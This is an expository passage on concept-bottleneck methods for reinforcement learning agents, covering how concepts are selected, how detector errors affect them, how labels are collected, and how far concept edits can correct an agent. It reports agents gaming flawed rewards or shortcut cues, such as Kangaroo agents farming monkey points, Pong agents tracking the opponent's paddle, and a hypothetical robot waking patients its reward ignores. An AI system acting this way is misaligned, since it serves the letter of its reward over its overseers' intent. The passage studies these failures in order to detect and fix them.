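In games, many useful concepts describe relations between objects. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduces agents called SCoBots, which detect objects and then compute relations such as the distance between two of them. According to the *Scobots Poster*, either an expert or a language model can supply the relations, and a person can remove some to stop the agent from learning shortcuts. In Pong, the readable relations revealed that agents tend to take a shortcut by following the opponent's paddle instead of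 the ball.

The name of a concept on the list still doesn't determine what it means in a particular game. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach the top of the screen, and "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player and the ladder are on the same platform. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching the flags, so the useful meaning of "left of the flag" is closer to "left of the flag and still above it".

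Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, let the agent learn these meanings. A language model writes the rules, such as "go right if you are left of a ladder", and a short piece of code for each relation that gives its general meaning. For each relation, a small network then takes the relative position of two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how true the relation is. Training minimises

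reward loss + c × (1 − κt/T) × alignment loss.

The reward loss is lower when the agent earns more reward. The alignment loss compares the network with the language model's code at 2,401 relative positions. The weight c sets how much this comparison counts, t is the current training step out of T, and κ sets how much the comparison fades. With κ = 1, its weight falls to zero by the end of training, and the agent can adjust the meaning to the game.

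Shindo and colleagues first trained agents in simplified games without enemies. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and where there are two figures, the first is for code by GPT-4o and the second for code by Claude:

| Where the meaning of the relations comes from | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| no relations, ordinary neural agent | 1,045 | 453 |
| reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
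| language model's code alone | 1,112 / 910 | 783 / 559 |
| language model's code and reward (GRAIL) | 3,540 / 3,625 | 874 / 981 |
| code by a human expert | 3,683 | 983 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the hint and the reward to come close to the expert's concepts. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, reward alone was almost enough. There the hint would mainly help keep the concept's meaning close to its name, which the score doesn't measure.

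GRAIL's reward loss can move the boundary of a concept so that states needing different actions fall on different sides. But the list of relations and the rules stay fixed, and each relation network takes only the current positions of two objects as input. If the right action depends on how fast an enemy is moving, adjusting "close to the enemy" cannot capture that speed.

Shindo and colleagues then restored the enemies, froze the concepts and added a neural policy that takes the pixels as input and shares control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's code had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the goal only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for the expert's concepts. In Seaquest, the expert's concepts had the highest score, 4,706, but never completed a full rescue, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's code completed about one per game. So concepts that are good for one measure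 of success can be poor for another. Because the neural policy can act on information the concepts lack, these results can't show whether the concepts are sufficient by themselves.

### Clear names or needed distinctions

Standard concept models, such as Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, are trained so that each concept matches human labels. This tells people what each concept is supposed to mean, but a perfect detector for "it is Tuesday" scores as well on label accuracy as one for "the battery is full", whether or not the concept matters to the decision. Training by imitation or reward makes the concepts more useful for the decision, but it can also make them match their names less closely.

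In GRAIL's Kangaroo experiments, the agent reached the goal more often as its concepts moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of the changes were sensible, such as limiting "left of the ladder" to one platform. But in other runs, usually with a low weight c, "left of the ladder" was also true near an unrelated ladder on another platform. The concept "on the ladder" became biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. An agent can score well with such concepts while a person who trusts the concepts' names misreads what it is doing.

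AnyBottle postpones the problem by naming concepts after it has selected them. With about a hundred concepts instead of thousands, a person can check every name, and an automated system can test a name by editing images and checking whether the concept activates. The names are still approximate. For the news articles, one language model described each concept and another used the description to predict when the concept would be active. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the true activations, so a typical description accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. For the whole pool of concepts, the correlation was 0.33.

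Prism's groups are harder to name because they can change when someone repeats the clustering. Pravetz ran K-means on the same data with three random seeds, and agreement between the results averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A second measure, based on shared information, gave 0.59, so the groupings have some structure in common, but someone who had studied the boards in C16 might not find the same group after the next run.

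A designer can combine named and unnamed concepts. She could start with named concepts, train a student to copy a good policy (the teacher), and look for situations that the concepts describe identically but in which the teacher acts differently. She would add an unnamed concept, from a pool like AnyBottle's, only to separate such situations, and could then study the few situations that concept separates to find a name for it. Stammer and colleagues describe a similar method for images by Shang and colleagues (2024), which starts with a bank of text concepts and adds learned vectors for classes that the bank explains poorly. For an agent, the designer would instead add concepts where the teacher's actions differ, starting where the wrong action does the most harm.

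## When concept detectors make mistakes

A concept that separates two states on paper helps the agent only if its detector reads both states correctly. Raman and colleagues give each detector an accuracy δ, the share of states in which it returns the true value, and treat its errors as independent. Suppose the detector for "the door is open" is 85% accurate, and the agent has to distinguish a state with an open door from one with a closed door:

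| Reading when open | Reading when closed | Probability | Different descriptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (right) | no (right) | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | yes |
| no (wrong) | yes (wrong) | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | yes, but swapped |
| yes (right) | yes (wrong) | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | no |
| no (wrong) | no (right) | 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 | no |

The detector therefore keeps the two states apart with probability

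δ² + (1 − δ)² = 0.745.

The states also differ in "the cell to the right is free". If the detector for that concept is 85% accurate too, both concepts fail to separate the states with probability 0.255² ≈ 0.065, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.935. With perfect detectors the second concept would waste a slot, but here it can separate the states when the first one fails.

### Putting accuracy into the selection program

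DRS counts a pair of states as separated as soon as one selected concept differs between them. Raman and colleagues' second algorithm, DRS-log, keeps the concept budget but replaces this all-or-nothing rule with the probability of separation. A single concept fails to separate a pair with probability 2δ(1 − δ), and the chance that all the selected concepts fail is the product of these numbers. The solver can add its unknowns but not multiply them, so the program needs the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

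ln P(pair merged) = Σ xⱼ ln(2δⱼ(1 − δⱼ)), summed over the concepts j with cⱼ(s) ≠ cⱼ(s′).

As before, xⱼ is 1 if the agent can use concept j. Each extra concept that differs between the two states lowers the sum, and a more accurate concept lowers it further. A 95% accurate concept contributes −2.35, and an 85% accurate one contributes −1.37.

Two 85% accurate concepts thus have a higher separation probability (0.935) than one 95% accurate concept (0.905). But the agent would usually do better with the single accurate one. Suppose the door is equally likely to be open or closed, and the agent receives rounded values. With the 95% accurate concept, it is right about the door 95% of the time. With the two weaker ones, it is right when both are right (72.25%) and half the time when they disagree (25.5%), which comes to 85%, the same as with one of them alone. A third 85% accurate concept would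 bring the agent to 94% by majority vote.

The formula has this flaw because it counts any difference between two descriptions, including differences due to chance. For example, a detector that guesses by coin toss gets a separation probability of 0.5. Passing unrounded scores to the policy, as Raman and colleagues do, reduces the problem because the policy can then give more weight to confident readings than to doubtful ones.

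### Errors that come together

Assuming that errors are independent makes a detector look better than it is when one value of the concept is rare. The commuter's cycle path floods one morning in a hundred. A detector that always answers "not flooded" is 99% accurate but never separates a flooded morning from a dry one, though under the noise model it would have a 98% chance of doing so.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example. An agent moves around an office of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. Its sensor reports coffee on 99% of visits to those two cells and on 1% of visits to the others. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the office, it reports coffee correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so only 65% of its reports are correct. A designer can calculate this from the two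 error rates and how common the concept is, but not from a single accuracy figure.

Errors in different concepts also tend to occur together. A detector network predicts "the door is open" and "the cell to the right is free" from the same few pixels, so whatever causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other. If the errors always occur together, the backup concept adds nothing, and the probability of separation stays at 0.745.

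Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much dependence between concepts matters for bird photographs. A standard concept model, which treats the 112 concepts as independent once it has seen the photograph, got 95.2% of them right. Park's model, which learns typical combinations such as black wings with a black body, got 96.1% right. The probability given to the entire correct description rose much more, from about one in 14 million to about 30% (a geometric average over photographs). The dependence is probably unusually strong here because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, so a model that mistakes one species for another gets every concept that distinguishes them wrong.

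In a game, errors can also repeat over time. An agent that walks into a closed door sees the same picture again, so the detector gives the same wrong answer. If errors were instead independent at each step, a detector that was wrong about the closed door 15% of the time would make five errors in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can exploit this mistake. A mining robot believes that a certain cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent, its belief that it has found gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten, although the true probability is still 30%. In the experiments, the robot learned to dig repeatedly in one cell. A cleaning agent made a similar error. It often stayed in the hallway and grew more confident with each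 step that the kitchen was clean, even though it had never gone in.

### An adversary with one flip per concept

Raman and colleagues also consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses where the errors fall. They prove that if no detector is perfect, the adversary can always raise the abstraction error to its maximum, the largest Q-distance between any two states. The adversary picks the two states that are furthest apart and flips every concept that differs between them in one of the states, so that both have the same description. This requires only one error per concept, so it is possible even with 99.9999% accurate detectors if there are a million states. Adding more concepts doesn't help, because the adversary can flip those too.

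In the ring of four states, the concept "the number is even" is enough for optimal play. If the adversary flips it in state 1, it becomes true in states 1, 2 and 4. This groups the states the same way as "divisible by 3", so the abstraction error rises from 0 to 1.9, and the average reward falls from 9.5 to 9.07.

The lemma rules out any useful guarantee on the abstraction error that rests on accuracy alone. It applies to every concept set, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another, and it is little help in estimating how often ordinary errors do serious damage. If the two most distant states differ in five concepts and each detector is 95% accurate, independent errors merge them with a probability of about 8 in a million. But the abstraction error is a maximum over all pairs, and with millions of pairs, some distant pair will probably be merged by chance, so the error can be close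 to its maximum even for an agent that plays well.

Even without an adversary, errors can fall on the concepts that most influence a classification, as Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained a bird classifier after flipping 40% of the concept labels at random. Average concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, but the share of birds the classifier identified correctly fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. The errors were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which had an accuracy of only 40%, worse than a coin toss, while the rest stayed near 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this inaccurate group.

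Concept detection errors are more likely to cause a wrong answer when telling 200 species apart than when choosing among a few moves, so an agent might lose less performance to them. But a designer who uses DRS-log should at least measure each concept's accuracy separately, and check it on the states where that concept affects the decision.

### More concepts or better detectors

Raman and colleagues repeated their comparison of selection methods using trained detectors in four of the five environments. In the fifth, Glucose, the detectors made no errors. Every detector was at least 95% accurate, except those for the velocity concepts in CartPole, which were at least 85% accurate. In CartPole, both DRS and DRS-log earned at least 58% more reward than the other methods. In MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing, they matched or beat every other method.

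These results don't show that DRS-log improves on DRS. When all the detectors have similar accuracies, the differences in accuracy have little effect on which concepts DRS-log selects, although it still gives weight to backups. A bank that mixed very accurate detectors with very inaccurate ones would be a better test.

In Pong, DRS did poorly with true concept values but well with imperfect detectors. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts it selected make better use of uncertainty. This may be because the detectors' scores are not rounded, so they can give the agent more information than a true yes or no. For example, a score for "the ball is above the middle" can show how far above the middle the ball is.

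They also varied the number of concepts and the accuracy of the detectors together. CartPole pays one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500, so their scores out of 100 convert directly into steps:

| CartPole setting | Best score | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 concepts | 38 | 190 |
| 85% accurate detectors | 43 | 215 |
| 3 concepts with 95% accurate detectors | 77 | 385 |

With two concepts, the agent can distinguish at most four kinds of situation, however accurate the detectors are. With 85% accurate detectors, adding concepts didn't get the agent past 43. In CartPole, at least, more concepts can't make up for a serious lack of detector accuracy, or the reverse. The exact figures are less certain because training in this game is noisy.

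In MiniGrid, more accurate detectors let the agent reach a given reward in fewer training steps, while more concepts let it reach a higher reward by the end. This is roughly what one would expect if detector errors are random and easy to recover from. A wrong reading sometimes makes the agent turn the wrong way, which makes it harder to learn which actions lead to reward and so slows training, but the agent can turn back. If a concept is missing, the agent never gets that information, however long it trains.

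With 95% accurate detectors, the MiniGrid agent scored 93 out of 100. The same accuracy wasn't enough for near-optimal performance in Pong or Glucose, so how accurate a detector needs to be depends on the environment.

### Training detectors from few labels

More accurate detectors usually need more labels, and somebody has to supply them. LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues that alternates between training the detector and the policy, also chooses carefully which pictures to label. In the key-and-door game it has a budget of 300 labels, split over two rounds, and each round goes as follows:

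1. The current agent plays for about 15,000 steps. The program keeps each picture with a probability of 0.1 until it has 1,500 candidates. Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so this spreads the candidates out.
2. Five detector networks train separately on the labels collected so far and then vote on every candidate.
3. An annotator labels the 20 candidates on which the networks disagree most. The five networks train again, and the process repeats until the round's 150 labels are used up.
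4. The agent's own detector trains on all the labels, and then it is the policy's turn.

The disagreement about a concept is

1 − (share of networks that give the most common answer).

If three networks predict that the door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, the disagreement is zero, and a label would probably improve them little. The method can miss errors that all five networks share.

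Each label here records all twelve of the game's properties for one picture, so 300 labels contain 3,600 answers. At a minute per picture, a person would need five hours for these. The joint method's 4 million labels would take more than seven years without a break.

Ye and colleagues compared LICORICE with three simpler ways to spend the same budget: labelling the first states the agent meets, labelling states at random points, and using the networks' disagreement but spending everything at the start. Rewards are percentages of what an agent earns with true concept values:

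| Game | Labels | Labels for joint training | LICORICE reward | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (from pictures) | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 36% |
| key and door | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 89% |
| moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 99% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 96% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 98% |

The large gains are in CartPole and the key-and-door game. In the other three, a simpler method came within a few points.

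Which part of LICORICE matters depends on the game. In CartPole, the reward fell to 53% when all the labels came from a single round, with no return for fresh pictures. In the key-and-door game, a single round still gave 99%, though the concept error rose from 5% to 9%. Keeping consecutive pictures mattered more there and cut the reward to 78%. It also made the labelled pictures much more alike, reducing the average distance between neighbouring descriptions from 1.12 to 0.25.

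In Pong, Ye and colleagues' agent earned 99% of the possible reward when trained with only 1,000 labels, even though its detector got about 65% of the concept values wrong. With 5,000 labels, the error rate fell to 24%, and the reward hardly changed. Raman and colleagues found that 95% accuracy isn't enough in Pong, but the two studies used different definitions of error. Ye and colleagues' properties have between 88 and 704 possible values, and any value except the exact one counts as wrong. Placing the ball one pixel too high counts as an error but rarely changes where the paddle should go. Their agent also kept all seven properties, whereas Raman and colleagues' agent kept a quarter of its yes-or-no concepts.

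High reward is therefore poor evidence that the description is correct. The 1,000-label agent plays almost perfectly, even though most of the numbers for its concepts are wrong.

### Labels from a model

Ye and colleagues also replaced the annotator with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can read images. The agent earned 83% of the possible reward in the key-and-door game and 88% in the game with moving obstacles, but less than 25% in the other three. Even in the key-and-door game, GPT-4o was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More GPT-4o labels didn't reliably help. In the game with moving obstacles, the agent earned 93% of the possible reward with 200 labels and 88% with 300, a difference small enough to be noise.

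Models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates are out of date. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses newer models such as GPT-5.1 to label yes-or-no concepts for a robot that handles objects, with no manual labels. A few human labels can still be worth adding. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), Debole, Passerini and colleagues combined a model's labels with human ones for image classifiers. This produced more accurate concepts than the model's labels alone, even when people labelled only 1% of the data.

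Another option is to keep unreliable concepts out of the decision. In *CDE* (2025), Mao, Liu and colleagues train a robot's policy to predict a model's concept labels as a side task. The policy gets an extra reward for accurate predictions, which steers exploration towards relevant objects. It doesn't take the labels as input, so a wrong label can't directly cause a wrong action. But this also means a person can't change the robot's action by correcting a label.

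## How relevance depends on reward, policy and the states sampled

Even when a concept can be detected perfectly, its relevance can depend on the state and the reward. A selection method can also drop a concept the agent needs if the sample leaves out the states where it matters.

### A destination that matters only after pickup

Jong and Stone studied how relevance varies by state in the Taxi problem. A taxi drives around a 5 × 5 grid with four coloured landmarks. A passenger waits at one landmark and names one as the destination. The taxi loses 1 point for every action and 10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and it earns 20 for a delivery. The taxi sometimes slips sideways, and the passenger may change the destination after the ride begins.

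Before the pickup, the taxi has to drive to the passenger regardless of the passenger's destination. To see whether data would reveal this, Jong and Stone ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, which gave them 25 estimates of every action value. For each taxi position, they looked for a single action that was at least as good as all the others for every destination. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to get a p-value for each comparison and kept the lowest p-value for each action, so one unsuitable destination was enough to rule an action out. If no action had a p-value above 0.05, they concluded that the destination mattered at that position.

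| Passenger | p-values at the 25 taxi positions | Does the destination matter? |
|---|---|---|
| waiting at the red landmark | 0.18 or more at all 25 | no |
| in the taxi | 0.0004 or less at 21, 0.44 or more at 4 | yes, except at those 4 |

At the four exceptions, north is a good move for every destination because of the walls. The best action therefore depends on the destination in only 84 of the 500 states (21 positions times four destinations). Action values depend on the destination in more states, because a longer ride lowers the value of every action even before the pickup. A selector that uses Q-distance also credits a destination concept for those differences.

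A concept set stays the same for the whole task, so it must include the destination even though the destination doesn't affect the choice of action most of the time. Someone who tested the destination concept only while the taxi was on its way to the passenger would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need it.

Jong and Stone also trained a simple rule learner on the states from 20 trips. It correctly found that the destination matters only when the passenger is in the taxi. But it also produced the rule that the taxi's row doesn't matter when the taxi is carrying a passenger in the rightmost column. Driving left is usually best there, but not if the passenger is going to the green landmark in the top right corner. Even so, agents with these rules learned much faster on new 10 × 10 grids than agents without them. The rules applied only inside options, so the agents could learn to avoid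 the bad options.

### When the reward leaves something out

*Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) restates an older definition by Dietterich, under which a variable is irrelevant if it never influences the reward or any relevant variable. The relevant variables are therefore those that influence the reward, directly or through other variables. Any other variable is irrelevant, however much a person cares about it.

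The following case is an argument from the definitions, not an experimental finding. A hospital robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per minute. Driving through a ward takes 2 minutes, or 7 if the door is locked and the robot has to wait for a nurse. Driving around the ward takes 4 minutes. The overseer doesn't want the robot to wake sleeping patients, but the reward doesn't penalize it for doing so.

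| Situation | Through the ward | Around it | Through the ward, if waking patients costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| door unlocked, patients awake | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| door unlocked, patients asleep | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| door locked, patients awake | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| door locked, patients asleep | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Under the original reward, "the patients are asleep" changes no action value. Two states that differ only in this concept have a Q-distance of zero, so DRS has no basis for selecting it, even when there is room for another concept. A set containing only "the door is locked" has value separation and an abstraction error of zero, which makes it perfect under the theory. Yet the robot drives past sleeping patients whenever the door is unlocked, and the overseer has no entry for "the patients are asleep" to edit.

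The designer could force DRS to keep the concept by fixing its xⱼ at 1, but a policy trained on the same reward would still gain nothing by responding to it. The reward must also penalize waking patients enough to change the best action. With a 1-point penalty, the unlocked ward would be worth 7 when patients are asleep, so the concept would affect the values but not the best action. The robot goes around only if the penalty is above 2 points.

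A designer could instead choose concepts without looking at the reward. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) keeps the variables the agent can change and those that affect how its actions change them. This method would keep both hospital concepts, because the robot can wake the patients and a locked door delays it. According to the paper, however, a reward could depend on any variable, so an abstraction that served every possible task couldn't leave anything out.

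*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that many tasks need only one or a few of the controllable variables, and uses each task's reward to derive a smaller abstraction for it. In the hospital example, this would again leave out the sleeping patients.

Real rewards have such gaps even in simple games. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and free a captured baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor also earns points. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that agents tended to stay there and punch. One agent's decision rules showed that it punched because a monkey was close. The researchers then added a reward for progress towards the baby, and the new agents completed the level.

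The new agents also scored more game points, about 4,050 compared with 2,777, so staying with the monkeys wasn't the best way to earn the original reward. The researchers had removed some concepts and actions as well, so the added reward may not explain the whole gain.

Writing a better reward can take several attempts. In Skiing, the same researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

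### States the reference policy never visits

DRS uses only states that the reference policy visits during play. Raman and colleagues sample these for 200,000 steps, or 10,000 when comparing optimal actions. If a situation comes up at random once every 10,000 steps on average, the larger sample will almost certainly include it, but the smaller one has a 37% chance of missing it. If it comes up once every million steps, even the larger sample has an 82% chance of missing it.

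More steps don't help with states that a good policy avoids. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) study a problem they call policy confounding. When an agent settles into a routine, a variable can look unnecessary, or one variable can stand in for another, but this no longer holds when something pushes the agent out of that routine.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in a maze called Diversion, where the agent observes its column and row. The shortest path never enters the bottom row, so an agent that keeps to the path can ignore its row. They then tested the agents with an obstacle that forced them into the bottom row. In a second maze, the agent normally collects a key before it reaches a door, so its position shows whether it has the key. The test started the agent near the door without the key. In a third maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must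 reach the goal of that colour. Its route normally shows which colour it saw, but in the test, ice made it slip from one route to the other.

Agents trained with proximal policy optimization did well in the original mazes, but their test scores fell once they had settled on a route. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, did well in both versions of the mazes when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored only the latest 10,000, its test scores fell too.

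The same thing could happen to DRS. If the reference policy never enters the bottom row, the concept "the agent is in the bottom row" has the same value in every sampled state, so it separates no pairs and DRS gives it no credit. Raman and colleagues also use proximal policy optimization, and they sample only from the finished policy, when it probably visits its narrowest range of states.

The concept policy is likely to leave that routine more often than the reference policy, because it has less information and its detectors make mistakes. In CartPole, for example, a good reference policy may never let the pole lean far, whereas an agent with inaccurate detectors often lets it fall. The sample may therefore contain no states in which the pole is about to fall, even though an overseer might want to step in during those states.

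Raman and colleagues also tested whether the reference policy needs to be well trained. In MiniGrid, they varied how long it trained, down to 100,000 steps, less than half the training they gave the MiniGrid policies they deliberately weakened for another experiment. Concepts selected by DRS and DRS-log still led to optimal reward, while those selected by the variance ranking and the greedy baseline did at least 18% worse.

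This is good evidence that DRS can tolerate a mediocre reference policy, at least in one small game. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of missing states, because a half-trained policy wanders more than a fully trained one, so its sample is probably broader, and the test measured reward in ordinary play. A more direct test would be to select concepts from a narrow sample and a broad one, then start both agents in unusual positions, such as next to the door without the key.

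A designer can broaden the sample by adding random actions, or by including runs from earlier versions of the reference policy or from the concept policy itself. Suau and colleagues found that replacing 20% of actions with random ones was enough to protect agents in the maze with the coloured signal, but not in the maze with the key. DRS would also need accurate action values for the added states, and the same number of concepts would have to separate more pairs of states.

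### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Some misleading correlations come from the game itself, so a broader sample of play doesn't remove them. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the height of either one reveals the height of the other.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) seems to be the first paper to report that agents exploit this, based on the decision rules of one of its SCoBots. In the frame examined, the agent moved its paddle up because of its distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

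They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents dropped to the level of random play. Nothing had suggested this weakness in the ordinary agents. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network, had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player.

To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the normal game, the new SCoBots averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the earlier SCoBots.

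The researchers couldn't have worked out which object to remove from decision-relevance alone. In the normal game, if the agent knows the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle, the other height is almost redundant. Raman and colleagues' concept bank for Pong includes both heights, and once DRS has selected enough concepts for one, those for the other add almost nothing to its objective. The researchers also needed to know that the agent's task is to hit the ball, and that the opponent's paddle only happens to follow it.

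*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes the same point about agents that reason over objects. Describing the game as objects doesn't remove the correlation, so an agent that watches the opponent's paddle still fails as soon as the opponent behaves differently.

Changing the game is one way to find such problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 200 variations of Atari games, most meant to be no harder than the original. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. People who had practised the original games did better on the variations in 13 of 15 games, while every type of agent got worse overall. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20%, but still did much worse after many changes to the rules of play. Readable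 concepts allow people to find bad habits but don't remove the need to check for them.

### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, apply a similar idea to self-driving cars. Examining every camera picture at high resolution takes a lot of computation, but a quick look at low resolution can miss a pedestrian. Their method uses the car's planner, the program that chooses the driving action, to decide where to look more closely. It inserts a hypothetical object at one place after another and checks whether the planner's action would change:

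Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S) }.

Here S is the list of detected objects, π is the planner, and oₓ is a hypothetical object in state x, which includes the object's distance and how far it is to the side. Z(S) therefore contains the places where a missed object would matter.

Their main planner calculates how hard the car must brake to stop before each object in its path. It slows down if the answer is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². For a car driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary object d metres away, the required braking is 10²/(2d) = 50/d, so:

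| Nearest detected object | Action | Where a missed object would change the action |
|---|---|---|
| none | keep speed | up to 50 m ahead |
| truck at 30 m | slow down | up to 14 m ahead |
| pedestrian at 10 m | brake hard | nowhere |

The same undetected cyclist 40 m ahead matters in the first row but not in the other two. At 20 m/s with nothing detected, a cyclist would matter anywhere within the planner's 80 m range.

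In the last row, the pedestrian might be a false detection, so the method also rechecks the detected objects that justify the current action. Pham Cong and colleagues call these objects the support. If the pedestrian does not exist, the action changes, and so does the region where a missed object would matter. The method therefore repeats both checks until it has nothing new to examine.

Testing objects one at a time has the same weaknesses as testing concepts one at a time. If two pedestrians each justify hard braking, removing only one doesn't change the action, as with duplicate concepts, so the support includes both. Two objects that don't matter separately could also matter together, like the two switches of the stairwell light. This can't happen with the braking planner, because only the most demanding object affects its action. For this planner and one other type, Pham Cong and colleagues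 prove that the method returns the same action as a full high-resolution check. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped picture as in the whole one, and that the crops cover every place where an object would matter. Real pictures meet these conditions only approximately.

On three sets of driving recordings, the method chose the same action as the full check in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames and processed about a quarter as many pixels. In frames where the car needed to brake and the quick look had missed the most important object, the method matched the full check 88% to 94% of the time. Using a medium resolution everywhere matched it 75% to 81% of the time and required processing more pixels than the method did.

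The method corrected 87% to 92% of the frames in which the quick look led to a different action from the full check. It corrected 76% to 87% without the hypothetical objects, and only 39% to 44% without the support. Most of the errors apparently came from misjudging objects that the quick look had detected, not from missing objects. The method found 41% to 75% of the important objects that the quick look had missed, depending on the recordings, but it can't find objects that the high-resolution detector misses.

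A designer could extend DRS's sample with hypothetical states. In a simulator, she could place the agent in the bottom row of the maze, or put the ball high while the opponent's paddle is low, and record which action the reference policy chooses. This would cover states that the policy never reaches on its own. But a reference policy that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle would choose the wrong move, and one trained on the hospital robot's original reward would choose the same route whether or not the patients were asleep.

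## What concept edits can and cannot correct

The hospital robot uses a single concept, "the door is locked", to decide whether to drive through a ward. Suppose an overseer sees the robot heading for one full of sleeping patients. She checks the concept and finds that its value is accurate, so she has nothing to correct.

### The ceiling on truthful edits

A truthful edit replaces a wrong concept value with the true one, which undoes a mistake by the concept detector. In the key-and-door game, this can be enough to stop the agent from walking into a closed door. But if two states s and s′ share every true concept value, then

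g(s) = g(s′), and therefore π(g(s)) = π(g(s′)).

If two states have the same true concept values, a policy without memory has to treat them alike, so correcting those values can't produce different actions. A policy with memory might tell the states apart by what came before, but not because of the correction. Even with every concept value corrected, the agent can earn no more reward than the best policy that uses perfect concepts.

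In the ring of four states, the ceiling for "the number is even" is 9.5, the same as the most an agent that sees everything can earn. The ceiling for "divisible by 3" is 9.07. It is lower because the agent moves left in state 1 when it should stay, even though the concept's value there, "no", is correct.

An agent with a faulty detector can do better than the ceiling by luck. Suppose the detector wrongly returns yes in state 1. The agent then stays, and because it sees the same picture at every step, it keeps staying and earns 10 points. If the overseer corrects the value to no, the agent moves left and earns 9.1 points, so her accurate edit lowers its score by 0.9.

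Correcting every concept may also leave the agent below the ceiling, because an edit doesn't change the policy. *Measuring What Matters* tests models that check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid exactly when all 27 are true, so the concepts are enough to determine the right verdict. When a model is too uncertain about a board, it passes the board to a human, who can verify the concepts. With all 27 verified, three of the four types of model still gave no verdict on 38% to 49% of these boards. The part of the model that turns concepts into a verdict was still too uncertain about boards that break only a few rules.

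### Measuring the ceiling

A second task in the same benchmark shows the ceiling itself. Models classify pictures of fictional robots as Glorps or Drents from their body parts. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, and the label depends only on whether the feet are pointy. The training pictures contain six of these shapes. The "discovered" concept set has a separate concept for each of those six, as an annotator who had seen only the training pictures might write it. The "oracle" set has a single concept for pointy feet.

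In the test pictures, 40% of the robots have one of the four unfamiliar foot shapes. All six foot concepts in the discovered set are then truthfully no, and the description doesn't show whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the standard concept model had the following accuracy:

| Concept set | Familiar feet | Unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|
| oracle | 93% | 91% |
| discovered | 92% | 77% |

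The labelling rule explains the 77%. A robot gets 6 points for each of five features, such as a round head, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. A robot with a total above 16.5 is almost always a Glorp.

A robot with at most one of the five features is a Drent whatever its feet look like, and one with at least four is a Glorp. These cases make up 12 of the 32 possible combinations. In the other 20, the feet often decide the label. A model that doesn't know the shape of the feet, or whether the robot has elbows (neither concept set includes them), can be right at most just under 64% of the time. If all combinations are equally common, the ceiling is

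(12 × 100% + 20 × 64%) / 32 ≈ 77%.

The corrected model was therefore already as accurate as it could get. An ordinary neural network that used the pixels was correct on about 88% of all the test robots, compared with about 86% for the model that used the discovered concepts, after all corrections had been made.

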